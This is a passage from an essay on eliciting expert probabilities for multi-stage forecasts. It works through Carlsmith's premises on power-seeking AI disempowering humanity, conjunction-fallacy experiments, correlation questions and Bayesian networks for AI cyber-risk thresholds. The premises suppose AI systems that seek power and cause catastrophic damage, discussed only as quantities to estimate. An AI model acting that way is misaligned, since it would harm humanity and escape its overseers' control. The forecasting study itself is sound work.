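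Carlsmith's short and long versions don't show whether his answers drifted towards 50%, because he tried to keep their totals consistent. Soares answered both versions himself. His answers to the short version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and his quick answers to the long version multiply to 69%. He takes the difference as a sign that he hadn't fully corrected for the problem. Some of the difference may be legitimate, because the short version is broader.

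Soares thinks the later conditional probabilities should become so high that further splitting hardly lowers the total. If two surprising stages have already happened, some force is probably pushing all of them along. Carlsmith largely agrees, but replies that some claims really are conjunctive. For example, the chance of being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, should be tiny. He would look for the force behind the correlation and make it a premise. If Trump's chances depend mainly on whether he is an unusually effective campaigner, the analyst should ask how likely that is, then ask how likely he is to win the nomination if he is one and if he isn't, because he might win either way. The chain then branches like the two-world example, and the expert doesn't have to infer the hidden cause halfway down the list.

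None of these faults is in the chain rule itself. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, several people objected that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" blurs the difference between multiplying stages and doing it badly. Their example was how he treated Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics works, meaning that people frozen after death can later be revived. Yudkowsky called it an egregious case without showing which numbers were wrong. One commenter argued that, because Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well, the most likely explanation if they did might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make the later obstacles smaller. As the commenter noted, adjusting some 30 probabilities in this way is daunting, which is a good reason to use fewer stages.

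### When success is the conjunction

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Carlsmith's model as its example of a conjunctive model, in which several conditions must all hold for the catastrophe to happen, and Soares's as its example of a disjunctive one, in which any of several conditions is enough. Cautious probabilities, such as 50% for each condition, push the total down in a conjunctive model and up in a disjunctive one. With six independent conditions at 50%, the chance that all hold is 1 in 64 and the chance that at least one holds is 63 in 64.

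Carlsmith tried to guard against framing effects by restating his argument in terms of avoiding catastrophe. Soares objects that this version is a disjunction, since humanity is safe if any one premise fails, so it has the same bias as the original. He would also have people estimate survival as a conjunction. In his example, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Someone might cautiously give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival.

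Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the report, made a related point by comparison with board games, where a player often thinks about which positions would make winning nearly certain. Lifland thinks Carlsmith's premises draw attention to whether particular AI systems will disempower humanity, when the harder question is how the world could reach a state in which nobody deploys such a system. Carlsmith responded that a broad focus on good outcomes would bring in misuse, other risks and much else that his report doesn't cover. Lifland's own probabilities for the six premises were 65, 90, 75, 90, 80 and 95%, which multiply to 30%.

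Carlsmith also doubts that survival requires all three of Soares's conditions. For example, humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare. If conditions are necessary for an outcome but might not be enough, their product is an upper limit on its probability. If they are enough but the outcome could also happen in other ways, the product is a lower limit, as with Carlsmith's 5%. A good reason to ask experts for the probabilities of both catastrophe and survival is that the answers can reveal a gap. An expert who gives 5% for catastrophe and 22.5% for survival, and thinks both lists of conditions are complete, has left 72.5% unaccounted for.

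Disjunctive arguments can mislead in the opposite direction. Someone who lists ten independent routes to disaster and gives each 5% gets a total of about 40%. If the right figure for each was 1%, the total should have been just under 10%. People seldom do this calculation explicitly. More often they call the case for disaster disjunctive and leave the listener to imagine a high number, which is harder to check than a product of stated probabilities.

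### How people judge conjunctions and conditions

According to the multiple-stage argument, totals will be too low, but experiments mostly find that people overestimate the probability of a conjunction when they judge it as a whole. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, had people choose between a gamble on one simple event and a gamble on a compound of several. Their choices suggested that they judged the compound's probability to be too close to the probabilities of its components. People who do this overestimate the chance that all of several events will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will.

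A plausible story can strengthen the effect. In July 1982, researchers tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group gave the probability that the US and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other gave the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The second can't be more likely than the first, but the geometric mean of its estimates was 0.47%, compared with 0.14% for the first. In another experiment, 58% of students thought a man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. When the question combined one man's heart attack with an unrelated man's age, only 29% made the mistake.

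The size of the error varies too much for an analyst to correct it by a fixed factor. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, compared repeated and one-off events, with and without causal links, and concluded that people use different strategies to judge conjunctions. Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, report that people rate the conjunction as more likely than one of its parts at least 80% of the time for some events and very rarely for others.

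A direct estimate of a staged catastrophe is a judgement of this kind, so a vivid story may inflate it, while poor conditioning may deflate the product of the same expert's stage probabilities. If the direct estimate is 15% and the product is 5%, you can't tell from the gap which of them is wrong.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, found that people judge a hypothesis more likely when its description lists the ways it could be true, and less likely when it lists the alternatives. For example, people tend to give death from "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" a higher probability than death from "a natural cause", though the two mean the same thing. A list of stages may have the same effect as a list of alternatives, because the catastrophe could fail to happen at any stage. An analyst can offset this by asking for reasons why each stage would happen as well as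 why it wouldn't.

An analyst can ask for a conditional probability directly, or ask for P(A and B) and P(B) and divide the first by the second. Zhao, Shah and Osherson (2009) compared the two methods in *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability*. In their first experiment, 45 students saw displays of 20 coloured shapes, shown too briefly to count, and answered questions such as how likely a randomly selected shape was to be square "assuming that it is red". The table gives their average answers at three levels of the true probability.

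| True conditional probability | Direct answer | Calculated by division |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 35% | 70% |
| 67% | 63% | 93% |
| 89% | 82% | 103% |

Division gave poor estimates because the students overestimated the conjunctions, averaging 19% when the truth was 10%, and at the higher levels also underestimated how common the red shapes were. Asking "what percent of the red shapes are squares?" instead changed the answers by only about two points. But Tversky and Koehler found that the sum of people's estimates for the parts exceeds their estimate for the whole by less when they judge frequencies, so the "out of 100 worlds" wording may help a little and probably does no harm.

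In their third experiment, Zhao, Shah and Osherson asked 557 people online about 12 pairs of future events, such as a merger of NASA and the European Space Agency by 2030 and a human landing on Mars by 2050. For that pair, for example, different people judged the probability of the landing given the merger, the probability of both, and the probability of the merger. The direct conditional answers averaged 45%, while dividing the probability of both events by that of the single event gave 91%, and more than 100% for five of the pairs. These answers can't be checked against true values, and nobody judged the probability of the Mars landing on its own, so the 45% may reflect very little conditioning. Still, the results are a strong reason to ask for the conditional probability directly.

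None of these experiments tests whether breaking a forecast into stages makes it more accurate. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used stages all the time and that nobody seemed to think the method inaccurate. This is one person's memory, but it is some evidence against avoiding the method altogether.

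### Checking the answers against each other

An analyst can't check a stage probability against the truth, but can check whether an expert's answers are consistent. Let A be the event that governments fail to agree on limits for advanced AI, and B the event that an AI system causes a trillion dollars of damage. An expert says that P(A) is 40% and P(B given A) is 70%. The analyst then asks for P(B) with nothing assumed about A. Since A either happens or doesn't,

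P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A)

and rearranging gives

P(B given not A) = [P(B) − P(A) × P(B given A)] / P(not A)

The expert's first two answers contribute 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%, to P(B). What the expert says about P(B) then determines the rest.

| Stated P(B) | Implied P(B given not A) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −5% | Impossible |
| 40% | 20% | A makes B much more likely |
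| 70% | 70% | A makes no difference |
| 80% | 87% | A makes B less likely |
| 90% | 103% | Impossible |

An answer of 40% passes, but the analyst should still ask whether the expert believes that damage would be only 20% likely if governments agreed. Experts may have clearer views about this probability than about the ones they gave.

The check can also expose an expert who isn't conditioning. In the two-world example, someone who says 60% for every stage, with or without conditions, is consistent. But those answers imply that stage 2 would still be 60% likely if stage 1 didn't happen, when the correct figure is 37.5%. Asked about that case directly, the expert may notice that failure at stage 1 makes stage 2 less likely, so success at stage 1 must make it more likely. Some stages can't happen unless the earlier ones do. For these, P(B given not A) is zero, and in this example P(B) has to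 be exactly 28%.

When an answer fails, the most likely causes are rounding and a misread question. If the expert rounds to the nearest 5%, then 40% and 70% could mean as little as 37.5% and 67.5%, which multiply to 25.3%, and a stated 25% could mean as much as 27.5%, so rounding can explain the contradiction. If the gap is too large for rounding to explain, the analyst should read the questions back, because the expert may have given the probability of A and B together when asked for B alone.

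If neither explains it, the analyst shows the expert the impossible figure and asks which answer to change, without proposing a replacement. With P(B) at 25%, the expert can raise it to at least 28%, lower P(B given A) to at most 62.5%, or lower P(A) to at most about 36%. Changing P(B) leaves the product for the two stages at 28%, because P(B) was only a check. Either of the other changes lowers the product to 25% or less. The analyst should keep both the original and revised answers so that others can see how much the total depends on the revision. If the expert stands by all three answers, the analyst can report the total both ways, but shouldn't adjust a number and present it as the expert's own.

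## Eliciting the correlation between uncertain quantities

The chain rule requires only one conditional probability for each stage, but many experts would rather give a range, such as 20 to 60% for premise 3, because they are unsure of the exact figure. Models also have other uncertain inputs, such as the speed of AI progress or the number of people attempting an attack. If these quantities are correlated, sampling each one independently can give the wrong total, so the analyst has to ask the expert how strong the correlation is.

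Most elicitation tools offer little help with correlations. One of the field's technical obstacles listed in *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) is that methods may handle only one quantity at a time.

### Four ways to ask

Take the commuter's railway again. An expert is unsure how deep tomorrow's snow will be and how late the morning train will run, and has given a median for each, 5 cm and 20 minutes. Each quantity is therefore equally likely to fall above or below its median. The analyst could ask any of these questions:

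- What is the correlation between the depth of the snow and the delay, from −1 to 1?
- How strong is the relationship, on a scale from "very strong negative" through "none" to "very strong positive"?
- How likely is it that both quantities fall on the same side of their medians (deep snow and a long delay, or light snow and a short one)?
- If the snow is deeper than 5 cm, how likely is the delay to be longer than 20 minutes?

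The answer to the last question is a conditional exceedance probability. An expert who thinks snow is unrelated to delays will say 50%, and one who thinks snow makes long delays more likely will give a higher probability.

The direct question usually asks for a rank correlation. To calculate one from past data, you would rank the mornings by snow and again by delay, then take the correlation between the two sets of ranks. The rank correlation is 1 if deeper snow always brings a longer delay, whether each extra centimetre adds one minute or ten. It can miss a relationship that changes direction, such as when delays are longest in moderate snow because the railway closes in deep snow.

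Verbal scales are easy to answer, but the answers are hard to convert into numbers. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) describes a seven-point scale that analysts convert into rank correlations in equal steps, so that the points above "none" become 0.33, 0.67 and 1. "Very strong" therefore becomes a perfect correlation, which few people who choose it can mean. Engineers who study human error use a scale for events instead of quantities, on which "high" dependence means that one mistake moves the probability of the next halfway to certainty, "medium" a seventh of the way and "low" a twentieth. If the next mistake normally has a 1% chance, that chance would rise to about 50%, 15% or 6%, respectively.

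The same-side question and the exceedance question always have the same correct answer. Each quantity is above its median half the time, so "both above" and "both below" are equally likely. If each has a 40% chance, the quantities fall on the same side of their medians 80% of the time. Since deep snow has a 50% chance, the probability of a long delay given deep snow is 40/50, also 80%. An expert who answers 80% to one question and 65% to the other has misunderstood at least one of them.

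A related question compares two cases. In an example from *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis* (Clemen and Reilly, 1999), the expert imagines two men chosen at random and estimates how likely the lighter one is to also be the shorter one. This is the probability of concordance. The question is natural when there are many cases to compare, such as men or winter mornings, but awkward for something that happens once. To relate the size of an endangered frog population to the temperature of its habitat, the expert has to imagine two independent populations, even though the species may have only one. Clemen and Reilly say the method may be less useful for one-time events such as global warming.

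### From an answer to a correlation

To turn an exceedance probability into a correlation, the analyst has to assume a copula. The usual choice is the normal copula, which links quantities in the way that a two-variable bell curve does, whatever shape each has on its own. If q is the expert's answer and r the correlation of that bell curve, then

r = sin(π(q − 0.5))

with the angle in radians. To see why, rescale both quantities so that each follows a bell curve centred on zero. Call the snow X, and write the delay as Y = rX + √(1 − r²) Z, where Z stands for everything else that affects the train and is independent of X. If you plot Z against X, the points spread evenly in every direction around the centre. Those with X above zero fill half the plane, an angle of π. Those with both X and Y above zero fill a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin r. The share of the half-plane that lies in the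 wedge is q, so q = 0.5 + arcsin(r)/π, and solving for r gives the formula. The rank correlation is then (6/π) × arcsin(r/2), which is slightly closer to zero.

| Answer to the exceedance question | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.31 | −0.30 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Small changes in q affect the correlation most near 50%. Raising q from 50% to 55% increases the correlation by 0.16, while raising it from 90% to 95% increases it by only 0.04. An expert who rounds to the nearest 10% therefore can't distinguish independence from a weak correlation. The formula also works for the probability of concordance, which equals q under the normal copula.

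An answer about medians reveals little about extremes. Ordinary snow might barely affect the trains while a blizzard stops them all. *Sequential Refined Partitioning for probabilistic dependence assessment* (2018) proposes a way to get more detail without the expert's answers contradicting each other. The expert answers the exceedance question for the medians, then for higher thresholds, with only one condition in each question. Before each new question, a computer calculates which answers are still possible and the analyst shows the expert that range. Suppose the expert puts the chance of a long delay at 75% if the snow is above its median. The chance if the snow is in its top quarter must then be at least 50%. The top quarter makes up half of the mornings with above-median snow, and only a quarter of those mornings have short delays, so even if all the short delays were in the top quarter,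 they would make up only half of it.

The paper illustrates the method with terrorism insurance. Sixteen specialists estimated how many attacks Central Asia and Western Europe would each suffer in 2017, and one specialist then judged the dependence. This specialist imagined a very violent year in Central Asia, considered what could have caused it, and then considered what the same causes would do in Western Europe. Different groups were active in the two regions, so the specialist gave a probability of 50% at the medians. The example shows that the procedure is workable, but not that it improves accuracy.

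### Adding a third quantity

Now suppose the expert is also unsure how late the replacement bus will be. If the snow is deeper than its median, the expert gives an 80% chance that the train's delay is above its median and an 80% chance that the bus's is. These answers limit the probability the expert can give that the train's and bus's delays are on the same side of their medians. Whenever the two delays are on opposite sides, the snow must be on the opposite side from one of them. Snow and train are on opposite sides 20% of the time, and so are snow and bus, so train and bus can be on opposite sides at most 40% of the time and must be on the same side at least 60% of the time.

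An expert who considers the train and the bus separately from the snow might easily say 50%. Converting the three answers gives correlations of 0.81, 0.81 and 0, which no three quantities can have. If each quantity is rescaled to have a variance of 1, the variance of 2 × train + 2 × bus − 3 × snow would be −2.4. A variance is an average of squares, so it can't be negative. Statisticians avoid this by requiring the correlation matrix (the table of correlations) to be positive definite, meaning that every such combination has a positive variance.

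With four or more quantities, checking them three at a time isn't enough. If an expert answers 37% for every pair among four quantities, each pair has a correlation of about −0.4. Any three of them pass the check, but the variance of the sum of all four would be negative. The normal copula therefore can't fit those answers, though another copula could.

Ordinary errors can produce an impossible set of correlations. Clemen and Reilly built a model of an imaginary airline's decision to buy a plane, with four non-zero correlations between inputs such as ticket price and hours flown. They tested all 81 combinations of raising each correlation by 0.25, lowering it by 0.25 or leaving it unchanged, and five were impossible. The other 76 had fairly modest effects. In half of them the expected profit stayed within 7% of the original figure, and in half the standard deviation, a measure of spread,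 stayed within 13%. Ignoring the correlations hardly changed the expected profit but raised the standard deviation from about $20,200 to $23,600.

An analyst who gets an impossible matrix can use a computer to find a similar, possible one, but Werner and colleagues point out that the expert may not agree with the result. Preventing the contradiction is better, and a conditional question does this: "Suppose the snow is deeper than 5 cm and the train is more than 20 minutes late. How likely is the bus's delay to be above its median?" Given the earlier answers of 80%, the reply must be between 75% and 100%, and any reply in that range produces a possible matrix. For example, a reply of 90% gives a correlation of 0.88 between the train's delay and the bus's.

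The conditional question also helps show why two quantities are correlated. If the train and the bus run late together only because both depend on the snow, their correlation under the normal copula would be 0.81 × 0.81, or 0.65, and the answer to the conditional question would be about 83%. This is a little above 80% because a late train suggests that the snow is well over 5 cm. A reply of 90% means that something else also links them, such as a staff shortage.

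However, the questions get longer with each added quantity. Morales Nápoles, in *Measuring Experts' performance in assessing dependence*, gives the example of a seven-variable model of aircraft flying into the ground under the pilots' control. The last question is about one variable, assuming the other six are all above their medians, which is a lot to imagine at once. An alternative is to ask for ratios, such as the bus's correlation with the train divided by its correlation with the snow. The possible answers are still restricted, and Werner and colleagues report that experts tend to think about the correlations themselves anyway.

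### Which question gives the best answers

In 1997, Clemen and Reilly asked 58 business students about the monthly returns on three pairs of investments. Each student estimated the correlation directly, gave a probability of concordance, and answered a percentile question. An example of a percentile question is "A man's height is at the 70th percentile. At what percentile would you expect his weight to be?" An answer of 60 is half as far above 50 as 70 is, which implies a rank correlation of 0.5. The table gives the average correlation from each method.

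| Pair | True correlation | Direct | Concordance | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 and Dow Jones indices | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Chrysler and a car industry index | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Chrysler and the drug company Eli Lilly | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Average error of a single answer | | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

All three methods put the pairs in the right order on average, but individual answers were poor. A student who said 0.74 for every pair would have had an average error of 0.26. The students found the direct question somewhat easier than the other two. Clemen and Reilly didn't claim that any method was more accurate than the others.

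In a larger comparison, *Assessing Dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) tested six methods in two experiments and found that asking directly for the correlation gave the most accurate answers. According to Werner and colleagues, the participants were business students with some statistical training, who judged pairs such as height and weight, or a share and a stock index. The students also found the direct question less difficult, their answers to it varied less, and it wasn't prone to the mathematical contradictions that some other methods produced. Conditional probabilities ranked fourth for accuracy and were among the worst for consistency. Asking for the probability that both quantities are low (or both high) was the least accurate method. The verbal scale did well despite its crude conversion to a correlation. Experience with the quantities and training in the method both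 improved the answers somewhat.

Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm (2014), in *Experimental results about the assessments of conditional rank correlations by experts*, set a harder task than relating familiar quantities such as height, weight and share prices. Their 14 participants, nine graduate students with statistical training and five researchers, judged how sulphur dioxide emissions from five groups of power stations in Alabama relate to fine particles in the air. The study used two datasets, one that followed the real measurements and one in which the strength of the correlations had been changed and one correlation made negative. Seven people answered exceedance questions about the real pattern and gave rank correlations for the altered one, first as a direct estimate and then as ratios. The other seven did the same with the datasets swapped. Each person's answers implied seven correlations,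 some of them conditional on other variables.

| | Average error, real pattern | Average error, altered pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate, then ratios | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Exceedance questions | 0.43 | 0.49 |

With an error of 0.4, someone could mistake independence for a fairly strong correlation. The participants had received both datasets a week earlier, so people judging something nobody has measured may well do worse. Direct estimates and ratios were clearly better on the real pattern, but not on the altered one. This could mean that direct questions work well when people understand the physics well, and lose their advantage when the system behaves unexpectedly. With seven people in each group, the difference could also be due to chance.

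The advantage disappears even for the real pattern when one compares whole correlation matrices. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible), the exceedance answers averaged 0.49 for the real pattern and 0.69 for the altered one, while the direct estimates and ratios averaged 0.52 and 0.75. None of these differences was statistically significant. The participants who gave the best ranges for single quantities were not the best at judging dependence, so an analyst has to test the two skills separately.

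Werner and colleagues cite several other researchers who call direct questions unreliable. Among them are Gokhale and Press, whose 1982 study found, on Werner and colleagues' reading, that even trained statisticians struggle to judge a correlation from a scatterplot. Clemen and Reilly cite the same study as evidence that people with statistical training do this reasonably well. Werner and colleagues also count Clemen and Reilly's experiment in favour of direct questions, although Clemen and Reilly declared no winner. The evidence for direct questions therefore comes mainly from Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, and applies mainly to people who already understand correlation.

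These findings are consistent with the earlier advice to ask for a conditional probability directly instead of calculating it from a joint probability, since asking for the joint probability gave the worst results here too.

Clemen and Reilly advise combining methods. An expert who gives a rank correlation of 0.7 can look at a scatterplot with that correlation and be told that it implies a 75% chance of one quantity being above its median if the other is above its own. If 75% sounds too high, the expert can revise the correlation. Winkler and Clemen (2004) found that averaging answers from several methods can also improve accuracy, as can adding more experts.

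### The nuclear accident studies

Exceedance questions remain common in practice, partly because the European Commission and the NRC used them in a joint project in the 1990s. The project examined the uncertainty in computer programs that predict the consequences of a reactor accident, such as how far radioactive material would spread and how many people it would harm. The analysts needed to know which of the programs' many uncertain inputs move together. Roger Cooke and Louis Goossens's guides to the procedure were among the first to cover dependence, and most later applications follow them, according to *Sequential Refined Partitioning for probabilistic dependence assessment*. Werner and colleagues note that the experts in these studies got used to exceedance questions, and take this as a reason to train people first. The poor results with students may partly reflect a lack of practice.

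Nuclear experts also refused to estimate the programs' transfer coefficients directly. These numbers describe how material moves from one part of the modelled environment to another. Analysts can instead ask about something measurable. For example, a common formula gives the sideways spread of a radioactive plume as A × xᴮ, where x is the distance downwind. Few people have an opinion about A and B, let alone the correlation between them. But an expert can give a range for the plume's spread at several distances, and a computer can then search for a joint distribution of A and B that reproduces those ranges. That distribution gives the correlation, so nobody has to estimate it. Sometimes no joint distribution fits, and sometimes several do, in which case the analyst needs a further rule to choose among them.

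### Asking about two of Carlsmith's premises

Suppose an expert gives premise 3, the alignment problem, a range of 20 to 60% with a median of 40%. Assuming the first three premises hold, the expert gives premise 4, a trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking systems, a range of 45 to 85% with a median of 65%. The exceedance question could be "Imagine that researchers you trust study both premises for ten years and you adopt their probabilities. If they give premise 3 more than 40%, how likely are they to give premise 4 more than 65%, still assuming that premises 1 to 3 hold?"

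The wording has to make clear that the researchers have raised the *probability* of premise 3, not found that it is true. An expert who misses this will describe the dependence between the two events, which the conditional probability for premise 4 already covers. The analyst also needs to know whether the range for premise 4 shows what the researchers might conclude on today's evidence, as it should. If the expert has already raised that range because the truth of premise 3 would be evidence of a more dangerous world, the average total needs no correction, and the correlation matters only for the spread.

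Suppose the expert answers 75%, which corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.69. If every value in each range is equally likely, this correlation raises the average product of the two probabilities from 26% to 26.9%, and Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 5.3%. An error of 0.25 in the correlation would change that total by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A rough answer is therefore good enough for this pair alone, but errors could add up if an expert misjudged all 15 pairs of premises in the same direction.

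An engineer would probably find such a question easier. Someone can release a harmless gas and measure how wide the plume is, but nobody will ever measure the true probability of premise 4. The ten-year study is hypothetical and only gives the expert something definite to imagine. The concordance question doesn't help either, because it would require comparing two separate histories of AI. Werner and colleagues mention that frequent feedback makes weather forecasters better at judging correlations, but no one gets such feedback on the path to an AI catastrophe. AI researchers do have one advantage, because many of them know enough statistics to answer the direct question.

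The analyst could follow the nuclear studies and ask about quantities that people will be able to measure, such as the share of leading AI systems in 2035 that testers catch pursuing goals nobody intended, and the cost of AI accidents that year. An expert can estimate how likely the accident cost is to be above its median if the share of systems is above its own, and the answer can eventually be checked. But somebody still has to judge how closely these measures track the premises, and there is no data on that.

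An answer of 50% needs a follow-up question. The expert may have considered how the difficulty of alignment affects both premises and concluded that the effects cancel out, or may have no idea. The formula gives a correlation of zero in both cases. If the expert has no idea, the analyst should run the model with several correlations instead of treating the premises as independent.

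## Choosing a model that carries the dependence

If an expert can give six good conditional probabilities, the chain rule is enough. Other structures help when experts find it hard to estimate conditional probabilities, when new evidence keeps arriving, or when the analyst also wants to know about outcomes short of catastrophe.

Six stages that each either happen or don't can combine in 64 ways. An expert would have to give 63 probabilities to describe all of them, and the last would follow because they add up to 100%. The plain chain needs only six because it covers only the combination in which every stage happens. It therefore doesn't include the probability of stage 5 if stage 3 fails.

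| Structure | What the expert gives | Numbers for six stages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chain | Each stage's probability given all the earlier ones | 6 |
| One-factor copula | Each stage's unconditional probability, and one correlation for every pair | 7 |
| Common cause | The probability of a shared cause, and each stage's probability with and without it | 13 |
| Bayesian network, if each stage depends directly on the two before it | A table of conditional probabilities for each stage | 19 |
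| Full joint distribution | The probability of every combination | 63 |

The shortest list of questions can be harder to answer than a longer one. The last of the chain's six questions requires the expert to imagine five earlier events at once, while each of the common-cause model's 13 questions has at most one condition.

### Adding a shared cause

In a common-cause model, the analyst names a factor that affects several stages and asks for the probability of each stage given each value of that factor. The analyst then multiplies the stage probabilities for each value and averages the products, weighting each by how likely its value is. The two-world example was a common-cause model in which the factor was how dangerous the world is.

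Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, describe an example from the *Reactor Safety Study*. A technician has to calibrate three instrument settings. If he got each one wrong 1% of the time, independently, all three would be wrong one time in a million. But he first has to set up his test equipment, and if he gets that wrong, which he does 1% of the time, all three settings will seem to need adjusting. The analysts judged that he would adjust the first without suspecting a problem, that 90% of the time he would become suspicious at the second and recheck his equipment, and that if he didn't, he wouldn't question the third either. All three settings therefore end up wrong 1% × 10% of the time, or one time in 1,000.

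Swain and Guttmann then divided the setup errors equally into small and large ones. A large error would make most technicians suspicious at the first setting, so it would hardly ever spoil all three. Including the shared cause had raised the estimate a thousandfold, and this slightly more detailed description of it halved the estimate to about one in 2,000.

For Carlsmith's argument, the obvious candidate is the difficulty of alignment. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and its difficulty affects only premises 3, 4 and 5. The figures below are invented, but each premise's probability averages to Carlsmith's number across the two cases.

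| | Premise 3 | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard | 60% | 80% | 55% | 26.4% |
| Alignment is easy | 20% | 50% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Average | 40% | 65% | 40% | 14.5% |

Multiplying the three averages would give 10.4%, and a total of 5.1% with the other three premises left at 65, 80 and 95%. Including the dependence raises the total to 7.1%. An expert who conditioned perfectly would also get 7.1% from a plain chain, by answering 40% for premise 3, 72.5% for premise 4 and 50% for premise 5.

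The common-cause version is easier to update. If a research result lowers the chance that alignment is hard from 50% to 30%, the analyst changes that one number and the total falls to 4.8%. With a plain chain, the expert would have to reconsider three conditional probabilities and might not change them consistently.

The calculation is right only if the stages are independent once the cause is known. *Customised Structural Elicitation* (Wilkerson and Smith, 2018) suggests checking such assumptions with questions in ordinary language. The analyst could ask, "If you already knew how hard alignment was, would learning about the trillion dollars of damage tell you anything more about whether humanity will be disempowered?" Many experts would say yes, because the damage also shows that governments failed to act on earlier warnings. The model then needs a second cause, such as how well governments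 respond, or a direct link between the two premises.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can include any number of such causes and links. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the variables that point to it. An analyst might draw arrows from alignment difficulty to premises 3, 4 and 5, from government response to premises 4 and 5, and from premise 4 to premise 5. The plain chain can also be drawn this way, with all the earlier stages as parents of each stage. Its six tables then contain 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 probabilities, 63 in total, and the chain rule uses one from each table.

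Once the tables are complete, a computer can work through the network in either direction. In the invented alignment example, observing that premises 3 and 4 have come true would raise the chance that alignment is hard from 50% to 83%, which would make premise 5 more likely.

The arrows an analyst leaves out of the diagram matter as much as the ones included, because each omission is a claim that one thing is irrelevant to another. Wilkerson and Smith illustrate this with a network about hunger in US neighbourhoods, based on meetings with specialists. The first version had no arrow between disposable income and government benefits. If asked whether knowing a neighbourhood's income would help to predict its benefits, a specialist might remember that income determines eligibility, so the network needs that arrow.

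Tables grow quickly. Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures*, give the number of probabilities an expert must supply for one variable:

N = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ × (s − 1)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the numbers of values the parents can take, and s is the number for the variable itself. Suppose premise 5 depends on premise 4 (true or false), alignment difficulty (easy, moderate or hard) and government response (weak, moderate or strong). Its table needs 2 × 3 × 3, or 18, probabilities. Adding the speed of AI progress, at three levels, raises that to 54. If premise 5 requires premise 4, half of these are zero, but experts must still answer 27 questions, each about a different combination of circumstances. Drury and colleagues warn that answering so many questions tires experts and makes them more prone to bias.

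The usual shortcuts assume that each parent acts on the outcome separately. The best known is the noisy-OR, for variables that are either true or false. The expert says how likely each cause would be to produce the outcome if it were the only one present, and the outcome fails to happen only if every cause that is present fails to produce it:

P(outcome) = 1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − qₙ)

Suppose three causes are present and would independently produce a serious AI accident 30%, 20% and 50% of the time. Under a noisy-OR model, the probability of an accident is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 72%. With ten possible causes, the expert answers 10 questions, one for each cause, instead of 1,024, one for each combination of causes. A related method, the noisy-MAX, handles variables with more than two values. In other methods, the expert fills in a few rows of the probability table and a formula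 estimates the rest.

Drury and colleagues think the assumption behind these shortcuts is usually too strong, and it looks especially doubtful for AI catastrophe. A power-seeking system and poor containment may each do little harm alone. The danger comes from the combination, which a noisy-OR can't represent. Drury and colleagues propose a compromise in which the analyst sorts the parents into groups, and the expert considers every combination within a group but treats the groups as acting separately. Six true-or-false parents would normally need 64 probabilities, but splitting them into two groups of three reduces that to 16.

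*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Krystal Jackson, Deepika Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to break risk thresholds down into variables that someone could measure. AI developers publish these thresholds to mark when a model becomes dangerous enough to need extra safeguards, but they often word them vaguely, with phrases such as "meaningful increase". In the paper's example, about phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money), one variable is the increase in the volume of attacks due to AI. It has four possible values, and its parents might include the availability of AI tools to attackers and the quality of phishing detection. The final variable could be the level of risk, from "Low" to "Intolerable". A developer or regulator could then see how the probability of "Intolerable" changes when a new model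 does better on a test, or which defence would lower it most.

The paper also explains how to combine opinion with data. The analyst treats an expert's estimate as if it came from a number of observations, and uses a larger number for a more confident expert. For instance, an estimate that an attack succeeds 30% of the time, given the weight of 10 observations, counts as 3 successes in 10 attempts. If attackers then succeed in 12 of 20 real cases, the updated rate is (3 + 12)/(10 + 20), or 50%. This shows how much evidence it would take to override the expert. But someone has to choose the initial weight, and an overconfident expert will get too much.

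The data for such a network can change quickly. The paper cites an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on links in phishing messages from an automated AI system, about the same as for human experts and far above the 12% for traditional attacks. In earlier modelling, AI matched human experts, at 30%, only under optimistic assumptions about its capabilities. A network built on that modelling would have needed new tables within a few years.

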